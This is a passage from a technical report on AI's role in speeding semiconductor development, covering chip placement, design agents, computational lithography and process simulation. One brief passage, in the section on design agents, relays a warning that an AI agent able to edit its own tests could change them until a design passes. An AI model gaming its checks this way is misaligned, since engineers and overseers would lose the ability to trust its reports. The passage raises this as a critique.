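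To test whether the proxy cost predicts final quality, the group compared the proxy costs of 30 AlphaChip layouts of one block with the results after full routing. On a scale where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated, agreement was 0.40 for wire length and only 0.09 for total lateness. Goldie and colleagues call the group's earlier version of this test flawed. If the finding is right, a better optimiser would not help much, because it would be optimising a score that poorly predicts the final result. An AI that tuned a manufacturing process inside a simulation could have the same problem.

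In a blind internal test at Google in May 2020, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial placer on 13 blocks and lost on 4. It beat another on 15 and lost on 1, with a few ties against each. Licence terms prevent Google from publishing the comparison, so outsiders cannot check it. Google also used AlphaChip's layouts for 10 blocks in one generation of its AI chip, the TPU, then 15 in the next and 25 in the one after. Google is unlikely to put poor layouts into chips it depends on, so the method appears to work for Google.

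As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published outside reproduction of AlphaChip's *Nature* results. Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, for example, favours learning how to score layouts from experts' examples. AlphaChip is a usable tool, but nobody has publicly shown that it beats the best conventional software.

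Who is right makes little difference to the speed of chipmaking. An expert placed each of the San Diego blocks in under 12 hours. Google's team needed several weeks for its own blocks, but even six weeks is 6% of a two-year design schedule.

### Agents that write and check designs

Long before placement, engineers write the design in register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which specifies how data moves through the chip in each clock cycle. They then verify the design by checking that the circuit meets its specification. Design-software companies now sell AI agents for both jobs that plan the work and run the tools themselves.

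The advertised speed-ups from AI in chip design are very large, but nearly all are vendors' own figures for single tasks. Wang collects several in *Between Spark and Silicon*. Cadence reports up to ten times the productivity on selected design and verification work, and says one checking loop shrank from five weeks to less than a day. Synopsys reports getting to validated RTL up to 50 times faster in a demonstration. Wang objects that each company chose its own task and baseline, and that none measured the schedule of a whole chip.

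Newer products cover more of the work. Synopsys plans general release of seven specialised agents by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Cognichip, a start-up, launched a system in September that takes a written specification, explores possible architectures, writes the RTL and verifies it. The company says this cuts design from months to days. Its chief product officer, Stelios Diamantidis, told Tom's Hardware that the system checks its own work so that designers don't have to become verification engineers (*Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*). Wang warns against relying on a system to check its own work. A system that misreads the specification can write tests that repeat the misreading, and one that can edit its tests can change them until the design passes.

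Independent tests give much lower results. *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) gave six agents 33 tasks that ran from a specification to a finished layout. Only 25% of the final digital designs and 35% of the analogue ones met all the requirements. Agents lost track of how one stage affected another, discarded working versions, and failed to repair faults that the tools had already diagnosed. On a benchmark from Nvidia and the start-up ChipAgents, the best agent, which ran on Anthropic's Fable 5.1 model, scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. These results make it hard to believe that today's agents have already cut whole projects from months to days. But scores like these have risen quickly in other fields, and superhuman AI would by definition do better than any human designer.

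The best evidence that AI can save a lot of time on a real project is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, which it designed with Broadcom to run its models. OpenAI says that the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, with its own models speeding up parts of the work. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years as the usual time for such a chip. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, an interview with OpenAI's head of hardware, puts the saving at half the typical timeline. SemiAnalysis counts about 16 months, starting from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team. Even that is fast, but it is unclear how much of the speed came from AI. OpenAI also had Broadcom's experience and plenty of money, and it was designing the chip only for its own use.

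SemiAnalysis's dates put the tape-out in about the autumn of 2025. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in late June 2026 that it had begun testing the chip and planned to use it for customers' queries later that year. OpenAI may have had working chips for a while before the announcement. But if the dates are roughly right, about eight months passed between the tape-out and the announcement, nearly as long as the nine months OpenAI counts for the design.

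### From a draft to a working chip

Checking accounts for part of the gap between the vendors' numbers and real schedules. In Wang's example, an engineer asks an AI assistant to remove a slow signal path from a buffer that passes data from one part of a chip to another. Within minutes, the assistant produces new code that passes the old tests. But the new buffer can accept data just as the next part of the chip stops taking any, with nowhere to store it. Engineers won't notice the error if the tests never make the next part stall.

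Even a correct change can force engineers to repeat many checks, because a one-line edit may move thousands of cells and invalidate the old timing report. In Wang's invented example, a change takes 100 hours, with 20 for writing the code, 10 for coordination and review, and 70 for checking. Writing the code 20 times faster makes the whole job only 1.23 times as fast. If engineers could also show that three quarters of the earlier checks still held, and spent four hours keeping the records that proved it, the job would go about three times as fast as the original. A superhuman AI would presumably be better both at writing code and at working out which checks to repeat, so it could save time on both.

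Mistakes that survive the checks are very expensive. Wang cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14% of chip projects succeeded with their first silicon, and 75% ran late. The survey had a commercial sponsor and relied on what companies reported about themselves, but the 14% is so low that even a large error would leave most projects failing first time. Each failure can mean new masks and another trip through the fab. If the other 86% each needed one more full pass of 120 days, the average project would lose about 100 days. (Some fixes alter only the upper layers of wiring and take less time, but some chips need more than one.)

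Better chip design could probably save the most wafer time by avoiding repeat passes through the fab. An AI that got chips right the first time would eliminate these repeats, however long each pass took. Wang points out that nobody has yet shown that agents reduce the number of repeats.

Wang also sketches how the time in a custom chip project might divide up, again with invented shares: 15% for writing the design, 35% for verification, 20% for integration and physical checks, 20% for manufacturing and assembly, and 10% for testing the finished chips. In his middle scenario for 2027 to 2031, AI shortens the project by 32%, and in his most optimistic one by half. A superhuman AI that did all the computer work instantly, and changed nothing else, would leave the 30% spent on manufacturing, assembly and testing, making the project a little over three times as fast. On the illustrative numbers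 used earlier for process development, instant thinking saved only 21% of the time, because thinking is a much smaller share of that work than of chip design.

### What this does for process development

Most of that gain does not carry over to new processes, because customers already start designing for a process years before it is ready, as they have for Intel's 14A. If design took weeks, customers could wait for the finished design kit, and the process team could change its rules late without invalidating their work. That would be convenient for both sides, but the process would not be ready any sooner.

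Design helps more directly when engineers tune it together with the process, which the industry calls design-technology co-optimisation. The value of some process choices depends on the circuits that people will build. For example, a process team may print a layer of fine wiring in one EUV exposure or in several exposures on older machines. Goldie and colleagues mention that printing a layer in several passes makes congestion set in at lower densities, so designers can't pack the parts as tightly. The process team could compare the cost of the exposures without designers, but somebody has to lay out a real processor under both sets of rules to find out how much area it would lose.

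Engineers can lay out a chip and estimate its performance before the manufacturing process exists. The San Diego group's 7-nanometre blocks used ASAP7, a design kit that Arizona State University and Arm wrote for research. No fab makes chips with it, yet the group could place and route complete processors and estimate their power and speed. A process team with an AI that did this work well could try hundreds of combinations of wire spacing, cell height and transistor shape, and run wafers only for the few that looked worthwhile. This would reduce the number of rounds in the formula for development time.

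The time AI saves in layout depends on the accuracy of the process design kit. For a process still in development, figures such as transistor switching speed and thin-wire resistance come from simulation and earlier wafers, and some will be wrong. Layout can show that a 10% narrower wire would be worth having if it worked, but not whether the fab can make it without breaks or whether it will last. The team still has to tape out test chips, and each one that goes through the whole process takes months. An AI could design a test chip in an afternoon, and might fit more useful experiments on it than people do.

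Some would object that none of this matters much, because better designs on existing processes will make new processes less necessary. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is good evidence for this view. SemiAnalysis, which benchmarked it in OpenAI's labs, calls it industry-leading. It is made on TSMC's 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. Any large customer could buy that process, and TSMC had been making chips on it for about three years when OpenAI taped out Jalapeño.

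Gains from layout alone are much smaller. The best and worst layouts in the table above differ by about 4% in power, whereas TSMC advertised its 2-nanometre process as using 25 to 30% less power than the previous one at the same speed. Architecture, meaning the choice of what circuits to build, offers far larger gains than layout, especially for a chip that does only one kind of work. But a company can make a given improvement only once, and improvements get harder to find after the obvious waste is gone. A better architecture also remains better on the next process, so companies would want both better architectures and new processes.

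Cheaper design may increase demand for new processes, because more companies could afford to design for the newest node and their orders would help pay for developing it. A superhuman AI would probably redesign chips first, since it could do that in weeks. The early gains might be large enough to make a wait of several years for the next process hurt less, but they would not shorten it.

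## Computational lithography

If a chipmaker copied a finished layout directly onto its masks, the light would not print it faithfully, so software first computes a distorted version that comes out right on the wafer. Engineers have done this for about thirty years, and it is now the largest computing job in chip manufacturing. It is also the best evidence against the first premise of the physical-iteration argument, that calculation cannot replace most of what engineers learn from real wafers.

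### Why the mask differs from the pattern

Light spreads out when it passes through a small opening. A scanner's optics collect only part of this light, so the image on the wafer is blurred. Corners come out round, lines come out too short, and a line with close neighbours prints at a different width from an identical line standing alone.

The finest lines a scanner can print in one exposure follow from a short formula:

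half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next, so half of it is roughly the width of a line. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The factor k1 covers everything else, including the mask, the angle of the illumination and the resist. Engineers can lower k1 towards 0.25 but no further, because finer lines scatter light at steeper angles. At 0.25 the optics only just collect the two beams that must overlap to make an image. Below that, the light reaching the wafer is uniform and forms no lines.

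EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and the standard EUV scanner has a numerical aperture of 0.33, so the wavelength divided by the aperture is 41 nanometres. *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports wiring printed at a pitch of 28 nanometres in a single exposure. The half-pitch is 14 nanometres, so k1 is 0.34. At the minimum k1 of 0.25, the same scanner would print a half-pitch of about 10 nanometres, and the newer "high-NA" scanners, with an aperture of 0.55, would print about 6. Chipmakers had to learn to correct masks long before EUV arrived, because the previous generation of scanners printed lines about a fifth as wide as the 193-nanometre wavelength of their light.

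Corrected masks have lines with wide ends shaped like hammerheads, edges that step in and out, and thin extra bars beside isolated lines. The bars are too narrow to print, but they make the isolated lines print more like closely spaced ones.

### Correcting a mask in a loop

The usual method is called optical proximity correction. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, who work at the chip company NVIDIA and the Belgian research centre IMEC, describe a typical version:

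1. Software cuts the outline of every shape on the mask into short segments.
2. A model of the optics and the resist predicts where each printed edge will fall.
3. The software measures the distance from each predicted edge to the edge the designer wanted. This distance is the edge placement error.
4. It moves the segments to shrink the error, allowing for how strongly the printed edge responds to a change in the mask at that spot.
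5. It rejects moves that would make the mask impossible to manufacture, for instance by leaving too small a gap, and goes back to step 2.

Their standard flow goes round 16 times. The prediction in step 2 rests on a standard equation of optics, which they simplify to

I = Σ λ_k |O ⊗ Φ_k|²

Here I is the brightness at each point on the wafer and O is the light leaving the mask. The Φ_k are a fixed set of patterns that describe the scanner's light source and optics, the λ_k are their weights, and ⊗ is convolution, a kind of blurring. To account for the resist's chemistry, the software blurs I again and places the predicted edge wherever the result equals a threshold.

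Inverse lithography drops the segments and solves for the whole mask as a free-form image. The resulting masks have curved shapes and tolerate more drift in the scanner's focus, but computing them usually takes about ten times as long. The search also gets stuck, because many masks are better than any similar mask but much worse than some quite different one.

Yang (2026), in *Pushing the Limits of Inverse Lithography with Generative Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this problem with a neural network that proposes several masks for the same layout. A short physics calculation improves each one, and the program keeps the best. Yang trained the network on how well its masks printed after that improvement, since a promising initial mask doesn't always lead to the best final one. On ten layouts from a 2013 contest, the average number of places where an edge missed by more than 3 nanometres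 fell from 32.8 to 25.2, with half as many steps as the best conventional solver. On a set of contact holes, the small vertical connections between layers, it fell from 40.4 to 6.5. But some of the accuracy on contact holes came with a loss of robustness, as the printed edges shifted over a 21% larger area when focus and exposure varied. Yang tested the masks only in simulation, with a simplified model of the optics.

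### What cuLitho saves

Correcting one chip's set of masks takes 30 million hours or more on ordinary processors (CPUs), according to NVIDIA (2024). TSMC was then moving into production with cuLitho, NVIDIA's software for running the calculation on graphics processors (GPUs). In joint tests, cuLitho ran 45 times faster than CPUs on curved masks and nearly 60 times faster on conventional ones. At those rates, a 30-million-hour job would take 500,000 to 670,000 hours, though an hour on a GPU costs far more than an hour on a CPU.

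Most of this speed-up has little to do with AI. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues corrected 25 test layouts 34 times faster on average by moving the work to GPUs. They had to rewrite nearly everything, because simulating the image takes only about half the running time on CPUs and, by Amdahl's law, speeding up that step alone could at most double the overall speed. A neural network then drafts the corrected mask, so the correction loop starts close to the answer and needs half as many rounds. This makes the process another 1.7 times faster, for a total speed-up of 57 times, not counting the time to train the network.

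The GPU version used some of the saved computing to make better masks. The CPU version corrected each mask only for perfect focus, because doing more would have taken too much computing. The GPU version corrected for three focus settings at once and, with the AI drafts, was still 24 times faster. IMEC then printed wafers with both kinds of mask. They were about equally good at perfect focus, but with the GPU masks the range of focus over which the patterns printed properly grew from 59 to 80 nanometres, and the average error in line width across that range fell from 3.7 to 3.0 nanometres. Wafers are never quite flat and scanners drift, so a wider range should mean fewer failures, and perhaps fewer rounds of experiments to fix them.

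NVIDIA (2026) reports a much smaller gain in TSMC's actual use, a 20 to 50% improvement in cost-effectiveness or cycle time over CPUs at the same cost of ownership. NVIDIA sells the GPUs, so it has no reason to understate the gain. Price explains part of the difference, since Mukhopadhyay and colleagues estimate that a 57-fold speedup cuts the computing cost of a layer only 5.7-fold. TSMC may also be using the extra capacity for harder calculations, or parts of its workflow may still run on CPUs, but neither company says so.

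It is hard to work out how much calendar time this saves. In NVIDIA's 2024 comparison, 350 GPU systems replace 40,000 CPU systems. If a CPU hour means an hour on one of those CPU systems, a mask set would occupy all 40,000 for about a month. But Mukhopadhyay and colleagues assume that a similar number of CPU servers can process 30 full layers a day, which would finish 80 masks in under three days. The two sources probably count hours differently. Either way, 350 GPU systems only match the old speed at lower cost, so a company has to buy more of them to get its masks sooner.

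Singh says in *TSMC and NVIDIA Transform Semiconductor Manufacturing With Accelerated Computing* that making masks faster shortens the whole development of a node, and NVIDIA adds that many process changes force engineers to redo the correction. This is plausible, but it saves at most days or weeks in each round that needs new masks, and many rounds don't. The denser trench oxide in the earlier example might well not need them. Computers already do the correction, so a superhuman AI would not speed it up merely by thinking faster. It would have to find better algorithms, which it probably could.

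### Writing the correction rules

Engineers still write the recipe that the correction software follows, which is slow work. A recipe can run to tens of thousands of lines because engineers add a special rule whenever they find a pattern that prints badly, and each new rule can interfere with earlier ones. The IMEC masks needed several such rules. One pulled the ends of facing lines back by a nanometre so that they would not merge, and another barely changed the lines near the wide power wires, because tiny changes there had large effects.

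*VPEvolve* (Li, Dong et al., 2026) gave this work to a language-model agent. The agent reads where the simulated errors are, changes a general setting or adds a local rule, reruns a commercial correction tool, and records the results. With ten runs on each of 20 small layouts, it reduced the average worst error per layout from 18.3 to 5.4 nanometres on the layer that forms the transistor gates, and from 22.1 to 15.7 on the lowest layer of wiring. A standard statistical tuning method barely improved either figure, because it could adjust existing settings but not create new rules.

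The agent ran on Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on four GPUs and is much weaker than the best models, so a stronger model could probably do better. But the layouts came from an academic 45-nanometre design kit, and the starting recipe left a lot of room for improvement. The process model also stayed fixed, so the agent never had to find out whether the simulator was wrong.

### Why calculation works so well here

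Lithography suits this approach because the optics obey equations known for decades, and a computer can check a proposed mask immediately. Errors are also local. Li and colleagues needed only a 2-micrometre margin around each test area, so software can correct pieces of a chip in parallel. A neural network's mistakes do little harm, because the ordinary correction loop starts from its draft and repairs them. In chip layout, by contrast, AlphaChip's quick score had almost no correlation with the signal delays in the finished design.

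Tests on wafers also confirmed the simulator's prediction that the masks corrected for three focus settings would do better away from perfect focus. Calculation already replaces most of the wafers that engineers would otherwise have to expose to find out whether a given mask will print a given pattern.

### Where the wafers come back in

The optical half of the model comes from physics, but engineers have to fit the resist half to measurements. They print test patterns at a range of focus and exposure settings, measure them with an electron microscope, and adjust the extra blur and the threshold until the predicted edges match the measured ones. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used a model calibrated for one type of ASML scanner. Engineers have to recalibrate the model for each new resist.

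This takes a short loop, because the wafers need only coating, exposure and developing before someone can measure them. Shiely, in *Manufacturing Intelligence*, writes that no amount of simulation can replace actual wafer measurements, and lists measurement capacity among the limits on how fast a fab learns. He works on lithography software at Siemens, which sells simulators, so he would gain by saying that simulation could replace measurements.

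Calculating the resist's behaviour from basic physics would remove the need for calibration, but researchers are not close to doing this. An EUV photon knocks an electron out of a molecule in the resist, which releases many slower electrons that cause much of the chemical change and blur the image as they spread. *Quantum Simulations for Extreme Ultraviolet Photolithography* (2026) notes that density functional theory, the usual approximation for calculating how electrons behave in molecules, fails to model EUV absorption accurately in one iodine-containing resist material.

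Random printing failures are a harder problem. An EUV photon carries 14 times the energy of a photon from the older 193-nanometre scanners. *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* (2024) explains that EUV therefore sets off only a fourteenth as many events in the resist for the same absorbed energy. With so few events, a tiny feature can get too little light by chance and fail to print, even if the mask is perfect. *A Comparison of the Spatial Statistics of Random and Defined-Sequence Photoresist Films* (2024) adds that the uneven arrangement of molecules in the resist makes this worse.

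Suppose that a contact hole absorbs 100 useful photons on average and fails to open if it gets fewer than 50. Photons arrive independently, so their number follows the Poisson distribution, and the hole fails about once in 85 million times. Large-scale production of logic chips needs a failure rate below 3 in 100 billion, about 400 times lower. If the scanner delivers twice as much light, and the resist then needs 100 photons out of an average of 200, the failure rate falls to about 2 in a million billion, but the exposure takes about twice as long. A better mask can help by sharpening the edges of the image, and an AI might design a resist that uses its photons better, but no calculation can predict which particular hole will fail. Failures at the production limit are also very hard to catch on wafers, because they are so rare that IMEC's 1.5 million measurements would almost certainly have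 contained none.

A mask shop must also turn the corrected file into a physical mask. It writes the pattern with electron beams, which takes hours for each mask, and then etches, inspects and repairs it. Singh blames slow computing for keeping inverse lithography off full chips for two decades. Yang links the recent return of interest in curved masks to the new multi-beam mask writer, which can draw curves without building them from thousands of small rectangles. Both computing and mask writing had to improve, because even an excellent algorithm in 2010 would have produced masks that nobody could write quickly.

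Mask equipment also changes slowly. ASML, TSMC, Samsung and Intel all want masks twice as long for high-NA scanners, so that they can print large processors without stitching two exposures together. Shilov (2026) reports in *TSMC, Samsung, and Intel shore up support with ASML* that the change may still take years.

Finally, no mask can exceed the resolution limit. Guerrero (2025), in *Physics-Constrained Adaptive Neural Networks Enable Real-Time Semiconductor Manufacturing Optimization*, trained networks to design EUV masks and reported errors under a nanometre on many of the larger patterns. On transistor fins 12.7 nanometres wide, the error stalled at 2.65 nanometres. Guerrero attributes the stall to physical boundaries that no computation can overcome, but the simulation grid or the training may have caused it. The grid squares were 6.3 nanometres wide, so each fin was only two squares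 wide, and the error fell to about 0.5 nanometres on a memory pattern with equally narrow features.

The resolution formula is better evidence than the experiment. Guerrero's fins have a pitch of 24 nanometres, which gives a k1 of 0.29 on a standard EUV scanner. That is difficult to print but possible. At a pitch of 18 nanometres, k1 would be 0.22, and no mask could print the lines in a single exposure. A chipmaker would have to split the pattern over several exposures or use a high-NA scanner.

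## Simulating materials and process steps instead of running wafers

Engineers can compute a mask because physicists have known the equations of light for more than a century. Most other process steps change the wafer through heat, chemistry or ion bombardment, and nobody has an equation that predicts the shape of a trench from an etcher's settings. Engineers still simulate these steps, at scales from a few hundred atoms to a whole process. At every scale, the simulations require some inputs that they cannot calculate, and many of these come from measurements on wafers.

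### Following atoms

Atoms bond through their electrons, which quantum mechanics describes extremely well, but no computer can solve the exact equations for more than a handful of atoms. Density functional theory (DFT), the approximation that works poorly for EUV resists, makes the problem manageable by tracking only the density of electrons at each point in space. Its computing time still grows roughly as the cube of the number of atoms, so simulating ten times as many atoms takes about a thousand times as long. An, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Etching-to-deposition transition in SiO2/Si3N4 using CHxFy ion-based plasma etching*, put the limit of DFT simulations at a few hundred atoms for a few picoseconds (trillionths of a second). A few hundred atoms of silicon dioxide make a speck about 2 nanometres across.

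Machine-learned force fields can simulate many more atoms than DFT can, and for longer. Researchers run DFT on many small groups of atoms, then train a neural network on the results to predict a group's energy and the force on each atom from the positions of nearby atoms. A simulation uses these forces to advance every atom's motion by about one femtosecond (a thousandth of a picosecond), then recalculates the forces. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of atoms.

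Lee and Choudhary (2026), in *Scaling a Universal Graph Neural Network Force Field to Billions of Atoms*, used a general force field, one trained on materials from across the periodic table, to calculate the force on every atom in a billion-atom cube of silicon. This took 43 machine-hours on small desk-side computers. The same calculation took 11 machine-hours for a layered structure like a transistor's gate, with 102 million atoms of silicon, silicon dioxide and aluminium. But each calculation covers a single instant, in a structure whose atoms the researchers had positioned themselves. Simulating how a process step would build or damage such a structure would take a thousand of these calculations for every picosecond simulated.

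The table shows how much atomic motion one day of computing can simulate. The first two rows are measurements from *A Lightweight Universal Machine-Learning Interatomic Potential via Knowledge Distillation* (Oh, You and colleagues, 2026), made with a small general force field on one workstation GPU. The other two are calculated from Lee and Choudhary's timings, which used a different force field on a slower machine.

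| Atoms | Side of a cube that holds them | Simulated time per day of computing |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1 nanometre | 9.9 nanoseconds |
| 70,000 | 10 nanometres | 0.17 nanoseconds |
| 100,000 | 13 nanometres | 0.025 nanoseconds |
| 1 billion | 270 nanometres | 0.0000006 nanoseconds |

An etch step lasts seconds or minutes. At the speed in the second row, simulating one second would take about 16 million years. Adding computers helps simulate larger systems but does much less to extend the simulated time, because each femtosecond has to follow the one before. Force fields fitted to a single material are faster. One that Lee and Choudhary tried on silicon ran 780 times as fast as their own force field, but simulating a whole second would still be far from practical.

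The results also contain two errors, one on top of the other. Lee and Choudhary's force field differs from DFT by about 0.05 electronvolts per atom on average, and DFT itself differs from nature. Small errors in energy matter because the speed of a chemical reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier E that the atoms have to get over:

rate = A × e^(−E/kT)

T is the temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and A is the attempt frequency, or how often the atoms have a chance to cross the barrier. At room temperature, kT is 0.026 electronvolts, so an error of 0.1 electronvolts in the barrier, which is common for DFT, makes the rate wrong by a factor of nearly 50. At 400°C the factor is between five and six. Atomic simulation is therefore better for finding which reactions happen than for predicting how many seconds a step should last.

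### Etching nine square nanometres

In plasma etching, a machine turns a gas into a mixture of ions and reactive fragments, and an electric field drives the ions into the wafer. An and colleagues, who work at Seoul National University and the Korean memory-chip maker SK hynix, got round the time limit by simulating only the moments when an ion lands:

1. They built a slab of silicon dioxide or silicon nitride, 3 nanometres by 3 nanometres across and 6 thick.
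2. They fired one ion at it, for example a carbon atom bound to a fluorine atom.
3. They followed the atoms for 2 picoseconds and then cooled the slab back to room temperature.
4. They deleted any molecules that would drift away as gas.
5. They fired the next ion, and repeated this 4,500 times or more.

If a real etcher delivers 10^16 ions per square centimetre each second, an ion hits a patch of this size about once a millisecond. The simulation therefore covers only a few billionths of the time between hits, on the assumption that nothing important happens in the rest.

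For most ions, the simulated slab lost about as much silicon per hit as slabs do in experiments. The simulation also helped explain why etching sometimes stops by itself. Carbon from the ions leaves with oxygen from the slab, and fluorine leaves with silicon. One carbon atom is enough to remove an oxygen atom, but a silicon atom needs two to four fluorine atoms, so the surface runs out of oxygen first. The leftover carbon forms a film that shields the slab. An engineer could use this to choose a better gas without running a wafer.

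But in one test, with carbon-fluorine ions at 300 electronvolts, the simulated etch removed more than 10 nanometres before the film stopped it, compared with 2 nanometres in the experiment. An and colleagues suspect the fourth step, because their program deleted gas molecules that had formed several nanometres down and might never have escaped from a real slab. When they deleted only the molecules within 2 nanometres of the surface, the result came much closer to the measurement. But they had picked that depth arbitrarily, and too few experiments exist to fit a depth for every ion and energy, so they went back to the original rule.

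An and colleagues also had to train separate force fields for the oxide and the nitride. Oh and colleagues avoided this with a general force field, a network with 105,000 parameters trained using one with 26 million. An earlier general model was useless for etching because it predicted that the energy of two atoms would drop when they came closer than about 0.08 nanometres, although in reality they repel each other strongly. It had been trained only on crystals near rest, where atoms never get so close. The new model handled such collisions. Its results came closer to experiments when the researchers enlarged the simulated patch from 4 to 9 square nanometres, because more atoms then shared the energy of each hit.

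Both groups compared their results with ion-beam experiments, in which one kind of ion hits a flat surface at a known energy. In a production etcher, many kinds of ions and fragments arrive together, and engineers control them only indirectly, through gas flows, pressure and power. Calculating what reaches the wafer requires a model of the whole chamber with reaction rates for dozens of species, and many of those rates have never been measured.

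### From a recipe to a trench

Simulators of whole trenches don't model individual atoms. They treat the surface as a boundary that retreats as particles hit it, at a speed that depends on a few internal parameters, such as how readily a particle sticks. Engineers cannot get these parameters directly from the recipe, so they have to fit them to real trenches.

Jia, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data*, calibrated an etch simulator with very few measurements. The group, from Purdue University and the memory-chip maker Micron, studied an etch that cuts deep holes in silicon for sensors and for the connections between stacked chips. They measured the depth and wall angle of a few holes in cross-section, then searched for simulator parameters that reproduced those measurements. A language model suggested the first values,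 a statistical model screened later ones, and the group ran the simulator with those that passed. On holes left out of the fitting, the normalised errors were 0.340 for one recipe and 0.249 for another. These errors combine depth and angle, so they don't translate directly into nanometres.

The holes left out of the fitting differed from the fitted ones only in width and number of etching cycles. They were etched with the same recipe, and each recipe needed its own fit. A simulator calibrated this way can predict how deep a known recipe will etch a wider hole. But a team developing a process mostly wants to know what a new recipe will do, and Jia and colleagues would have to etch some silicon with that recipe before they could predict its results.

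SK hynix has used NVIDIA's software to train a faster model of how the shape changes during the etches in its memory chips. *SK하이닉스, 반도체 공정 분석 30배 가속한 비결은 엔비디아 AI* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, covers a talk in Seoul on 9 November by Kim Jeong-hwan, a team leader at the company's research institute. Kim said that the company's etches have five or more stages, which makes the number of possible recipes very large. If each stage had ten sensible settings, a five-stage etch would have 100,000 combinations. The model is meant to match conventional simulation in much less time, and the company plans to use its output as further training data.

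The report doesn't give the etch model's accuracy or the number of wafers saved. A network that copies a simulator perfectly also copies its mistakes, so its speed helps only as far as engineers already trust the simulator. The 30-fold speed-up in the headline is for a different program, which calculates heat and mechanical strain across a whole chip. SK hynix compared several GPUs with 32 CPU threads, a small part of one modern server. Heat and strain also follow well-known equations, as light does.

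In Semiconductor Engineering's *Digital Twins For Packaging*, Gianni Klesse, head of data science at a division of the materials supplier EMD Electronics, calls physical models "almost always infeasible for high-volume chemistry". His group trains models on measurements instead, and has to keep retraining them because a fixed model gradually stops matching the real process.

### Simulating a transistor

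Once engineers know the shape of a transistor and what it contains, they can calculate how it will behave. A device simulator divides the transistor into a fine mesh and solves the equations for the electric field and the flow of charge at each point. One simulation covers one or a few devices and can take minutes to days. The industry calls device simulators and programs that simulate process steps TCAD, short for technology computer-aided design.

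If the same calculation could run backwards, it would save far more time. Engineers with leaking transistors could work out from the electrical curves which layer was too thin, without cutting the chip open. *AI and TCAD for Inverse Design and Defect Discovery* (Wong, 2026), a review by a professor at San Jose State University, describes several attempts. His group simulated many gallium oxide diodes and trained a model to predict each diode's structure from its current at different voltages. The model was almost perfect on simulated diodes outside its training data, but for real diodes it predicted layers metres thick and more dopant atoms than the material has atoms. Real curves contain noise and the effects of defects, which the simulator left out, and the model interpreted these as information about the structure.

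The group fixed this with a cruder model that reduced each curve to four numbers before fitting, which brought all the predictions for real diodes into the expected range. Training on simulated curves with added noise also helped. A later network that learned its own compact summary of each curve did about as well as one that used a device physicist's advice about what to look for.

Wong also used a network to calibrate the simulator itself, by finding seven parameters that describe how easily electrons move through gallium oxide. At first the network often returned a maximum mobility lower than the minimum, so the group added a rule against that. With the rule, the simulator matched 66 measured curves about as well as it had when Wong, with a decade of experience, spent tens of hours calibrating it by hand.

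The group has tried at most seven parameters, and Wong reports that accuracy falls beyond that. His rule of thumb is that a model must be trained on about three values of each parameter. N parameters therefore require 3^N simulations, which is 2,187 for seven parameters and about 3.5 billion for 20. Better sampling reduces these numbers a lot, but a process with 1,900 steps has thousands of settings. Wong hopes that language models will do better, because they have already learned some physics. In early 2024 his group had to fine-tune a model on 7,000 examples before it could write the input file for a simulated transistor with 18 parameters. By July of that year, a newer version of ChatGPT could do it when given a few examples.

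### A whole process in software

Lam Research, an American maker of etch and deposition tools, sells software that simulates entire process flows by building a three-dimensional model of a small piece of the chip, step by step. The software largely ignores chemistry. It represents an etch as a rule such as "remove 40 nanometres of this material, with walls that lean by one degree", and engineers take the numbers from measured wafers. Even so, Lam Research's *Process Model Precision* reports that a calibrated model reproduces the depth and width of etched transistor fins to within a nanometre.

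Simulation can catch some of the faults that take months to show up on real wafers. Later steps wear away the trench oxide, for example, and a geometric model can add up the losses in an afternoon if engineers have measured how fast each step removes the oxide. For a new, softer oxide, they would first have to measure those rates, which needs only short loops. The Samsung engineer's objection that a change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350 is therefore weaker for faults of shape.

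Semiconductor Engineering's *Accelerating GAA Logic Yield Optimization With Digital Twins* describes Lam's most detailed published test. Lam modelled a complete gate-all-around process and defined more than ten ways for it to fail, such as neighbouring transistors touching or a contact not reaching its target. When Lam varied the process settings at random around a starting point, 1.6% of the virtual runs had no failure. After a machine-learning program chose new targets for the dimensions measured during the process, 87.2% were free of failures. Short circuits between the transistor's gate and its source or drain fell from about 80% of runs to almost none.

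The article gives no results from wafers made to the new targets, so the gain has been shown only in the model. The model also covers only a tiny patch of the chip and leaves out dust, so its pass rate is not a yield in the usual sense. A process that fails 98% of the time probably has some easy improvements left, so the result shows little about the last stages of a yield ramp, when those are gone.

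Lam Research has since applied the method to DRAM, the chips used for a computer's main memory. *How Virtual Twins and Machine Learning Optimize DRAM Yield*, which Lam published in October 2026, presents the method as a way to find systematic failures with fewer wafer experiments. Lam profits from selling the software, but it also sells the tools that process wafers, so it has no obvious reason to want customers to run fewer wafers.

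### What the models leave out

One argument against replacing wafers altogether is that nobody has characterised some of the chemistry. Chipmakers now build many films one atomic layer at a time, with gases that react with the surface and then stop. Finding a gas that does this on a new material, and checking that it works, is slow and expensive, according to *LLM Agents for Knowledge Discovery in Atomic Layer Processing* (2025). DFT can suggest candidates, but its errors in the rates are as large as those above, so somebody still has to test them.

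Chambers are a second problem because no two are identical, and each one changes as its parts wear and its walls collect residue. A simulation of an ideal chamber misses these differences, and one fitted to a real chamber is out of date after the next cleaning. Contamination is a worse problem, because a trace of metal from a worn seal can ruin a transistor, and engineers don't include the metal in the simulation until they know it is there.

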